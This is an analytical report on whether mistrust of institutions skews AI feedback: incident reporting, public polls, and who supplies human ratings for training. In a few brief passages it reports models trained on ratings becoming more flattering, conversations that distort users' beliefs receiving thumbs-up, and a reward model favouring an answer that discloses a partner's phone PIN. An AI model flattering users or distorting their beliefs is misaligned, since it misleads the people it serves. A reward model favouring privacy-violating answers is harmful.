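People may also report to an institution they mistrust because they have nowhere else to go. Desmond and colleagues describe a 2006 survey by Lawrence Bobo and Victor Thompson in which 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would call the police after a burglary. Only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take their complaint seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents. Brantingham and colleagues note that Black victims of crime generally report it at higher rates than white victims. People have less to gain from reporting a chatbot's bad advice than from calling the police, so mistrust might reduce AI incident reports more than it reduces emergency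 calls, but none of these studies tested that.

### After the officer's conviction

On 20 April 2021, a jury convicted Derek Chauvin, the officer who had knelt on Floyd's neck, of murder. More than 23 million Americans watched the verdict live. Of roughly 15,000 killings by police since 2005, fewer than 50 had led to an officer being convicted of murder or manslaughter. The trial therefore offered an unusual chance to see whether people resume reporting after a wrongdoer is held to account.

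In the 2023 version of their paper, Ang and colleagues followed the call-to-shot ratio in 12 of the 13 cities around the date of the verdict and found little sign of a recovery. They suggest that people may see the problem as too deep for one conviction to fix. Desmond and colleagues found something similar in Milwaukee. Their model still showed fewer calls than expected from Black neighbourhoods weeks after the police department fired officers involved in Jude's beating, though that finding has the same weaknesses as the rest of their analysis.

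The evidence from the Chauvin verdict is also limited. People might need months to change their habits, and the ratio could have stayed low because gunfire stayed high. The conviction punished one man without changing how police departments worked, so it is weak evidence of what reforms might achieve. Still, the response to the verdict gives an AI company reason to doubt that dismissing the person responsible for a scandal will quickly restore reporting.

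### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

It is unclear whether mistrust of the police also keeps people from contacting other public services. Ang and colleagues cite one study that found calls to New York's 311 line, which handles problems such as potholes and fallen trees, declined after police used force, and another that found no such effect in Los Angeles. Both studies relied on the number of calls, which depends on how many problems occur as well as on people's willingness to report them. Microphone networks can't count problems like fallen trees, so researchers who study 311 need another way to separate changes in reporting from changes in the number of problems.

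Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found one in the reports themselves. Several people often report the same fallen tree, and cities usually record that these reports concern one incident. The method uses these duplicates in four steps:

1. The first report shows that an incident exists. Nobody knows when the incident began, so the researchers start the clock at this report.
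2. They stop the clock when the city inspects the problem or starts work on it, or after a fixed limit such as 100 days if that comes sooner.
3. They count the further reports that arrive while the clock is running. They leave out the first report because every incident in the records has one by definition, and counting it would make reporting look faster than it is.
4. They add up the further reports for all incidents of the same type in an area and divide by the total time on the clock.

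The last step gives the estimator:

λ = total number of later reports / total observation time

The reporting rate, λ, is the average number of reports per day that an existing incident receives. If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, the average wait between the start of an incident and its first report is 1/λ days, and the chance that an incident lasting T days receives no report is e^(−λT).

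Suppose that two areas each have four reported tree problems:

| | Total days on the clock | Later reports | λ (reports per day) | Average wait for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 5 days |
| Area 2 | 60 | 4 | 0.067 | 15 days |

If each problem disappears after 10 days, perhaps because a neighbour clears it away, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−2), or 14%, in Area 1 and e^(−0.67), or 51%, in Area 2. Four reported problems would then imply about 4.6 real ones in Area 1 and 8.2 in Area 2, but a city that counted only incidents would conclude that the areas had equally many. Liu and colleagues proved that, without the duplicate reports, nobody could tell these situations apart using the reports alone.

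In the real data, many more incidents receive no second report than a constant rate would produce, so Liu and colleagues added a term to their model to account for the excess. They also estimated how the rate varies with the type of problem, the condition of the tree and how dangerous an inspector judged it to be. The results are plausible. People reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, and were slowest to report problems with roots and pavements, which are harder to notice.

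### Differences between neighbourhoods

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. After accounting for the type and seriousness of the problem, they found that people in some neighbourhoods, such as downtown Manhattan, reported problems three times as fast as people in others, such as parts of Queens. Borough averages differed less. People typically took 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens.

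People reported faster in neighbourhoods with more residents per square mile, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white share of the population. Reporting was slower where more residents were Black, but slightly faster where more were Hispanic. Each association is modest. Reporting rates were about 6% higher in neighbourhoods where the white share was one standard deviation above average, and about 4% lower where the Black share was one standard deviation above average. No single characteristic nearly accounts for a threefold difference. In Chicago, Liu and colleagues again found faster reporting in denser areas and slower reporting in areas with more Black residents, but some of the other associations differed from those in New York.

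These differences could all have causes other than mistrust. More people walk past a tree in Manhattan than past one on a quiet street in Queens, although accounting for population density did not change the other associations much. Residents may also differ in whether they know about 311, have time to call or speak the language comfortably. The neighbourhoods that reported faster also had higher voter turnout, which could reflect education, trust in government or a habit of taking part in public life. Liu and colleagues mention both access and trust as possible influences but did not try to separate them.

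A city can correct for slow reporting without knowing its cause. New York's parks department has considered giving priority to problems that have probably gone unreported for longest, and sending inspectors to areas where reports come in slowly. The city typically resolved the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of their start in Manhattan, but took 14 days in Queens. Slow reporting explained only part of the difference, since inspections and repairs also took longer in Queens.

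An office that collects AI incident reports could use the same method for faults that many people encounter separately, such as a chatbot that gives every user the same dangerous medical advice. It would have to keep duplicate reports, and the reports would have to be independent. If one complaint spread on social media and prompted a hundred others, the office would greatly overestimate how readily people report. The method is also hard to apply to private problems. Liu and colleagues give the example of bed bugs in a flat. Similarly, when a hiring model wrongly rejects someone, nobody else is likely to see the error and report it.

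The method also cannot detect a group of users who encounter faults but never report them. If half of a chatbot's users report readily and the rest never do, duplicate reports show only the average rate. An office would learn more about mistrust by comparing reporting rates for the same kind of fault before and after a company's misconduct became public, ideally separating users who had heard about the misconduct from those who had not.

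## Surveys: which groups mistrust AI and the companies that make it

American polls from 2026 give little support to the idea that the racial groups that doctors, police and officials have treated worst trust AI companies least. One might expect this pattern if past mistreatment makes people reluctant to deal with those companies. Poorer people do trust AI less, but they also use it less, which could explain part of the difference. The polls are an indirect test, because pollsters more often publish each group's opinion of AI than its opinion of the companies.

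### Trust in the system, the company and the government

Mistrust of a chatbot, of the company that makes it and of the government could each affect a different feedback channel. People who think a chatbot is unreliable may not use it, so they never see its thumbs-up button. People who mistrust the company may refuse to rate or test its models, and people who mistrust the government may not send it incident reports.

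*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", the same share as in August 2024. More people, 67%, had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined, but its question covers any business that uses AI, not just the developers.

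A person might doubt that a company will act responsibly because they think it is careless, not because they expect it to act against their interests. A later Pew question comes closer to measuring institutional mistrust. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in November 33% of adults were confident that these leaders would act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about.

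Opinions of the government depend partly on who is in power. Between the two Pew surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in federal regulation of AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September in which 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. These questions concern national politics, so the answers are a poor guide to whether Californians would trust their own state's reporting portal.

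Pollsters have asked most often about trust in AI's answers, and their results vary widely. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, YouGov's *AI* (2026), from an online polling company, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll, used similar questions but different answer options:

| Poll | Adults | Answers that count as trust | Share |
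|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | 1,090 | "A lot" or "some" trust in information from AI | 50% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in AI to provide accurate information | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 | Can trust AI's information "almost all" or "most" of the time | 21% |

Another 49% of people in the Quinnipiac poll said they could trust AI's information only some of the time. Many of them might have told NORC that they had "some" trust. Comparing groups within one poll is therefore safer than comparing one poll with another.

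Another poll, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), surveyed 2,177 adults in February and March. It found that 47% trusted technology companies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 54% for the police and 74% for health care providers. Americans in general thus rate technology companies below two kinds of institution whose past abuses researchers have linked to lower cooperation.

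### Race, income, gender and age

Gottfried and colleagues published the answers about companies by political party (65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence) but not by race, gender, age or income. For those groups, the nearest substitute is what people expect AI to do over the next 20 years:

| Group | Use a chatbot | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be good for them personally |
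|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 43% | 21% |
| Black | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 36% | 23% |
| Asian | 70% | 24% | 41% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 29% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 17% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 20% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 17% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 17% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 34% |

Black adults were 8 points less likely than White adults to expect AI to harm society, and Hispanic adults were 7 points less likely. Both differences exceed the margin of error of about 5 points. But equal shares of Black and White adults (15%) expected AI to be good for society, and more Black adults were unsure (18% against 12%). Among people who gave an opinion, 43% of Black adults and 49% of White adults expected harm, a difference only slightly larger than chance could explain.

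Asian adults were the most optimistic, even after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. Asian Americans also have a history of official mistreatment in the United States, including the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. But Pew interviewed Asian adults only if they spoke English, and recent immigrants who don't may have different views.

NORC found no difference by race or ethnicity in trust in information from AI, but the report's charts divide people into only three groups: Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and other. If NORC used the same groups to compare trust, high trust among Asian adults could have hidden low trust among Black adults.

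The evidence that a legacy of abuse makes groups mistrust AI is mixed even in medicine, where one would most expect to see an effect. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Since 2022, the share who expected AI to worsen patients' health had risen by 12 points among Black adults and 11 among Hispanic adults, but it had also risen by 16 points among adults under 30, so growing pessimism doesn't require a history of medical abuse. Black adults were about as open as White adults to AI playing some part in decisions on insurance claims (39% and 40%), and Hispanic adults were slightly more open (45%).

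Racial differences may be larger for trust in government. In February, YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) asked 1,063 people how trustworthy federal agencies are. The share who called the National Park Service trustworthy exceeded the share who called it untrustworthy by 56 points among White respondents, 32 among Black respondents and 31 among Hispanic respondents. These are rough figures for one agency that has nothing to do with AI. If the same gap applied to an AI regulator, it would affect incident reports more than ratings.

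Views of AI differ more consistently by income than by race. In the NORC poll, 35% of people with incomes under $30,000 had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 58% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Quinnipiac University found that 36% of people in households with incomes under $50,000 said they could hardly ever trust such information, compared with 17% in households with incomes above $200,000. Yam and colleagues found that 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults.

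Poorer people may trust AI less because they have learned from experience to expect less from institutions. But they also use chatbots less, and people who use AI tend to trust it more. These polls cannot separate the two explanations. The same problem affects the smaller gap between men and women. In the NORC poll, 54% of men and 46% of women had at least some trust in AI's information, but women also used AI less.

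Gottfried and colleagues give no separate results for disabled or transgender people. If 1% of adults are transgender, a sample of 5,119 would include only about 50 of them, with a margin of error of around 14 points. Researchers would have to recruit extra transgender respondents for a more precise estimate, as Pew did with Asian adults. Disabled people are a larger group, and 6% of Pew's respondents, or roughly 300 people, said they could not work because of a disability. That would be enough for an approximate estimate.

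### Using AI without trusting it

People who use AI more are more likely to trust its answers. According to NORC, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it in their personal lives. Using AI could build trust, or people who already trust AI could be more likely to use it.

Frequent users still have doubts about AI, though. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. It classed people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Among heavy users, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, as did 69% of light users and 68% of non-users. Most heavy users (63%) also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

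Heavy users therefore seem to trust AI's answers more than they trust others with their data. The privacy question doesn't specify who would cause the harm, so some people may have been thinking of criminals or the government instead of AI companies. Similarly, people under 30 were the age group in the Pew survey most likely to use chatbots and most likely to expect AI to be bad for society.

Some people may use AI despite their doubts because the alternatives are worse. *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts* (Gore, 2026) reports research finding that Black Americans use AI for mental health support because of gaps in access to care, yet fear that the technology is racially biased. They resemble the Black Americans who said they would call the police after a burglary but did not expect the police to take them seriously. A company that looked only at how often Black users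 opened its chatbot could easily conclude that they trusted it when they were using it out of need.

Half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they can't give feedback through a chatbot's own buttons. Pew asked these non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how their personal information would be used for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%, and fear of being judged for 3%. People could give several major reasons, so many of those who worried about their data may also have had no interest in chatbots, and persuading them that their data was safe would not necessarily make them users.

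The buttons are also likely to under-represent older and poorer people, because fewer of them use chatbots. Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots about as much as White adults do, so the buttons would not under-represent them for this reason. The polls don't measure whether users in each group are equally likely to press the buttons.

### Differences between countries

The *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), by the American polling company Morning Consult, finds distrust of AI almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. Average net trust (the share who trust AI minus the share who don't) is about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia, so distrust is not highest in the countries with the worst histories of foreign exploitation. This is consistent with the evidence of lasting medical mistrust in Central Africa, because Lowes and Montero found that this mistrust had not spread to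 other institutions. A continental average is also weak evidence about trust in the villages that French medical teams visited.

Britain fits the pattern for rich English-speaking countries. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants. People can dislike a company for its effect on jobs, for example, without expecting it to mistreat anyone who rates its chatbot.

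### From stated trust to participation

Neither the questions published by Gottfried and colleagues nor those in the Annenberg surveys cover whether people would rate a model's answers, test it for faults or report harm. YouGov came closer when it asked people what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. But an AI system conducted the interviews, and the 1,100 or so participants had chosen to chat with it, so anyone who mistrusted AI too much to discuss it with a machine would be missing. YouGov warns that the participants do not represent the country.

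Even a direct question would measure only what people say they would do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time. Some people may be just as willing to rate answers for a company they mistrust if the pay is good, while others may say they trust a company but never help it.

The most mistrustful people may also be missing from the polls. Pew recruits its panel by post, and 12% of the people it approaches respond. Of those it then invites to join, 74% agree, but only 40% of those who joined were still active in February 2026. Of the active members invited to this survey, 87% completed it. Multiplying the four figures gives an overall response rate of 3%.

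Because so few people respond, a modest difference in willingness to respond could change the results a great deal. Suppose that 70% of Americans actually lack confidence in AI companies, and that 2.5% of them respond, compared with 4% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 3%, and 59% of respondents would lack confidence, which is the figure Pew published. Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points does not cover this kind of error, and its weighting by age, race, education, party and volunteering might not remove it.

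The bias may be smaller than this, because most people drop out before they could know that a survey is about AI. Mistrust of AI companies would then matter only if it went with mistrust of pollsters or of institutions in general. The bias could also run the other way if people with a grievance against technology companies were especially keen to give their opinions.

Pollsters could use a panel to test whether stated mistrust predicts participation. Annenberg interviewed 93% of its February–March respondents again in the summer, so pollsters can reach the same people months later. They could ask panel members how much they trust a particular AI company, later invite them to rate that company's chatbot, and compare trust levels between those who accept and those who decline. The test would miss people who never join panels, but it would record who took part instead of relying on a guess about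 willingness.

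## Human feedback datasets: who supplies the ratings and what changes with the raters

Groups of people rate AI answers differently, and models trained on one group's ratings behave slightly differently from models trained on another's. This supports the claim that missing raters can skew the data. But no known study has measured whether people who decline to rate AI models trust AI companies less than people who accept, so any effect of mistrust on the ratings is still a guess.

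### Where the ratings come from

Developers collect ratings from paid annotators, volunteers on public comparison sites, users of their own products and participants in public-input exercises. They also write down how a model should behave and have AI models generate or rate training examples based on that description. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report that training now often includes such synthetic data but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rulebook as "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". Developers rarely publish how much each source contributes to a particular model.

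*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels suggested by a model. Checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions, so their backgrounds may now have less influence on the final label.

Few details are public about who annotates most of the data behind reward models, according to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025). One of the fuller company disclosures is old and concerns InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Eckman and colleagues report that 22% of the workers who labelled its data were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi.

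Public datasets are better documented. PRISM, which researchers collected in 2023 and released in 2024, links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares Community Alignment, a dataset built by researchers at Meta, with PRISM and with HH, an early Anthropic dataset. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of models by people from 22 demographic groups. The French government runs a comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

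| Dataset | Raters | How they came to take part | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 115 | Paid crowd workers | 169,352 |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Prolific, a platform for paid studies | 27,172 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | A data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour | 233,319 |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and UK | Prolific, at £9 an hour | 119,890 judgements on five criteria |
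| compar:IA | Unknown | Unpaid volunteers | Over 250,000 |

A large number of comparisons can come from a small number of people. In HH, each annotator supplied almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so losing a few annotators could have changed the data noticeably. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. As with any quota, the people who take part may still differ from others in the same group.

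### PRISM and the people who came back

PRISM recruited census-matched samples of 300 people each in the US and the UK, and ran 33 smaller studies to cover the rest of the world. The participants were still mostly White (65%) and native English speakers (59%), and half were under 35. Each person described how an AI model should behave, then held conversations in which they rated answers from up to four models.

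In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 for a new experiment that paid £12 an hour. They describe the returning group as similar to the original. But dividing the number who returned in each group by the original number reveals some large differences:

| Group | Took part in 2023 | Returned in 2025 | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 530 | 35% |
| Aged 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
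| Aged 55–64 | 197 | 96 | 49% |
| White | 969 | 336 | 35% |
| Black | 122 | 50 | 41% |
| Hispanic | 121 | 53 | 44% |
| Asian | 95 | 29 | 31% |
| Did not state ethnicity | 86 | 21 | 24% |
| Did not finish secondary school | 43 | 5 | 12% |

These rates are based on the assumption that both counts use people's answers from 2023. If participants instead gave their details again, some younger people would have moved into an older age group, which would exaggerate the difference between age groups.

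Black and Hispanic participants returned slightly more often than White participants, but both differences could be due to chance. People who had not stated their ethnicity returned less often than everyone else (24% against 36%). Mistrust could explain this gap if they were more worried about how researchers would use their data, but they may also have disliked the categories or been less interested in the study. With so many comparisons, the gap could also be a coincidence.

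A return rate also reflects more than hesitancy, since some people had probably left Prolific or missed the invitation. And everyone in PRISM had already agreed to rate AI models once, so the data exclude the people most opposed to doing so.

### Volunteers, users and public consultations

Visitors to compar:IA type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site opened in October 2024 and had received more than 300,000 unique visitors by February 2026. Anyone who agrees to let others reuse the data can vote, without an account, name or email address. This may reassure people who worry about their privacy, but it also means nobody knows who the voters are. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection affects the site's ranking of models.

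Schools and universities use the site heavily, and an online course in digital skills was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. The voters are therefore probably younger than the general population. They may also include people who would never have volunteered, because a student whose teacher opens the site in class is likely to vote whatever they think of AI or the government.

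Changes in ratings from a company's own users are also hard to interpret without knowing who started or stopped contributing, as with changes in the number of 911 calls. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations for which users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had left feedback, looking for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of feedback conversations with these signs also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Claude might have changed, different users might have started leaving feedback, or users might have come to trust AI more and confide in it.

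Public-input exercises ask people about a model's rules as well as its answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed parts of the document where they disagreed. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the participants came from 19 countries, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then turned the results into proposed rules, which it reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the remaining disagreement was spread evenly or came mostly from a few groups.

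In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.

Both companies' exercises were small enough to recruit people carefully, but a count of 1,000 participants does not show how many others declined. OpenAI had reason to expect trouble recruiting participants. It had earlier paid outside teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it reports that they struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology and to make their methods open enough for the public to trust.

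### How much groups of raters disagree

In HUMAINE, people's preferences varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once and picked the better one. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models within each group, and a model's rank in a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model by the French company Mistral, came second among Britons under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and also among older people in both countries.

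Differences can be larger when people judge sensitive content. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, many of them designed to provoke harmful replies. The answers came from a model without safety filters. After accounting for country, age and other characteristics, they reported these differences:

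- Men rated answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did.
- Conservatives rated answers as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated answers as 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than White participants did.

The percentages come from a statistical model of ratings on a five-point scale, and in such models they normally refer to odds, not average scores. If so, the differences are smaller than they look. Odds that are 44% higher would raise a person's chance of giving a favourable rating from 50% to 59%. In the earlier example of groups A and B, opinion differed by 30 points and unequal participation produced an error of 2.7 points. With a 9-point difference and the same participation rates, the error would be 0.8 points, which could reverse a close result but would not change most results.

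Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A rater's gender, politics or race therefore only weakly predicts how that person will rate toxicity. The study did not compare people by trust, which might predict ratings better or worse.

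Raters can express a preference only if the answers they are shown differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model produces only secular replies, a religious rater has to choose among them, and the data will not show what that person wanted.

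In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the polling company YouGov showed 15,000 people in five countries answers chosen to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences in the range the models covered. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model that wrote four answers to a question produced none that reflected traditional values, or none that put security first.

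Recruiting the missing people would achieve little in such cases. Everyone's recorded answer is similar, so the covariance in the nonresponse-bias formula is close to zero, but only because the question was too narrow. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. They tested this method by having an AI judge choose answers that fitted a particular value, then training models on those choices. With ordinary answers, the trained models expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. With deliberately varied answers, the kind Community Alignment uses, they did so 70% to 90% of the time.

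### Models trained on different people's ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the differences between raters carry over to a model. They trained seven small and medium-sized language models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' answers. Answers scored 0.035 lower for toxicity after training on women's ratings than on men's. They scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as about 3 to 5 percentage points.

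The scores depend on how GPT-4o-mini rated emotional awareness. Its ratings agreed with expert reviewers' 85% of the time but may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so they may have had a different standard, and a judge using that standard might have reversed the result. The scores therefore don't establish that feedback from White or liberal raters produces better models.

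How researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every rating, including conflicting ones, lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority's view of each answer lowered it by 0.158. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, because majority voting turns several ratings of an answer into one. Earlier studies that Eckman and colleagues cite also found that models made different predictions when trained on women's labels instead of men's, or on Asian people's instead of White people's.

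PRISM-X suggests that much of what raters teach a model is common to most of them. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a small language model on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together, and another that also learned each person's own preferences. The returning participants then compared first replies from four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings and each person's own | 31.8% |
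| Trained on pooled ratings only | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Original model with a written description of the person | 17.7% |

After full conversations, people scored the personal version only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. If individual tastes conflicted sharply, pooling them should have lowered the scores more. Some of the shared taste was for long answers. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Training also made the models more flattering, and participants rewarded flattery.

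These results count against the idea that leaving out a few groups would ruin a general-purpose model. But PRISM's raters were fairly diverse, the experiment did not test a model trained on ratings from a narrow group, and the only judges were people willing to rate AI models twice.

### Reward models and African American Language

Mire and colleagues looked for skew in reward models themselves. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite them in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. They then checked whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher.

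All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in standard English, but scored an answer that gave away the number higher when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

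It is less clear whether the reward models penalise the dialect itself. They all scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals, but speakers of the dialect had judged text produced by these rules only moderately natural, so awkward wording could be part of the reason. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the standard version, nine gave higher scores to the African American Language version, and two showed no clear difference. This test is not conclusive either, because the texts had no prompt and reward models normally score responses to prompts.

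The loss of accuracy is a real skew, but the study does not show its cause. Too few Black annotators may have contributed ratings, or annotators of any race may have rated the dialect lower. The language models underlying the reward models were probably also trained on much less text in the dialect. Even if a shortage of Black annotators were the cause, it might have arisen because nobody invited them. A stronger test would be to train two reward models that differ only in whether speakers of the dialect supplied some of the ratings.

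### Whether AI raters can stand in for missing people

Current evidence gives a developer that cannot recruit a group little reason to rely on an AI model answering as a member of it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared AI raters with people who had judged the safety of AI-generated images. The AI raters matched the people poorly overall, and telling them which demographic group to represent improved the match only slightly and inconsistently.

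*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that telling a model to judge as a member of a group can make its ratings less accurate for the groups this method is supposed to help. In models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the method moved ratings towards the group's real ratings. After such training, it still did so for majority groups, but it moved ratings further from those of minorities. When the trained models judged how offensive a text was, they raised their ratings for every group, whether or not that group's members took more offence than average. The paper concludes that the instruction moves a model towards a stereotype of the group.

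Kirk and colleagues tried to imitate individuals instead of groups. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, showed it that person's four conversations and asked which one the person would like best. It was right 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People's own scores and rankings of the conversations pointed to the same favourite only 69% of the time, so 69% is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. Across all participants, the simulated rankings put the four models in nearly the right order. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it avoided topics that real people raised, such as abortion and immigration. Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested a simple method and that a newer model with better training might do well enough to be useful.

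A better model would still need information about the people it imitates. The profiles in PRISM-X came from people who had taken part. The developer would have to guess the views of someone who refuses to give a company any data from the answers of people who agreed, and those people may differ in relevant ways, such as how much they trust companies.

### What raters are for

How much the choice of raters matters depends partly on what their ratings are meant for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

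On the extension view, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A company might write a policy on medical advice and pay people to mark which answers follow it. The best annotators are those who most reliably judge as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. If mistrustful people stay away from this work, the company loses little as long as others can apply the policy equally well.

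On the evidence view, ratings help designers learn something they do not already know. A few doctors are more useful than a cross-section of the public for judging whether an answer about medicine is true. To learn what a community finds offensive, designers need either people who know the community well or a representative sample of it. Mistrust may keep away people with rare knowledge, such as speakers of a dialect, and it may distort estimates of public opinion.

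On the authority view, annotators help decide how the model should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne argues that they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions to some degree. Coyne also argues that organisations can hand over some of their power, as governments do when they set up independent agencies, so annotators can have authority over a company even though it hires them and writes their instructions.

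On the authority view, a group's absence is a problem even when it doesn't change the result. If groups A and B agreed on a question, B's absence would not change the majority, but B would still have had no part in the decision. A company could answer that people who turned down an invitation gave up their say voluntarily, but that answer is weaker if they declined because of how the company had treated them.

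Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of judgement, instead of collecting every rating in the same way. This is sensible because most models need all three roles, so a single figure for the diversity of a company's raters is a poor measure of whether the company asked the right people the right questions. In OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec, the participants' role was closer to evidence than to authority, since the company reviewed the results and decided which changes to make.

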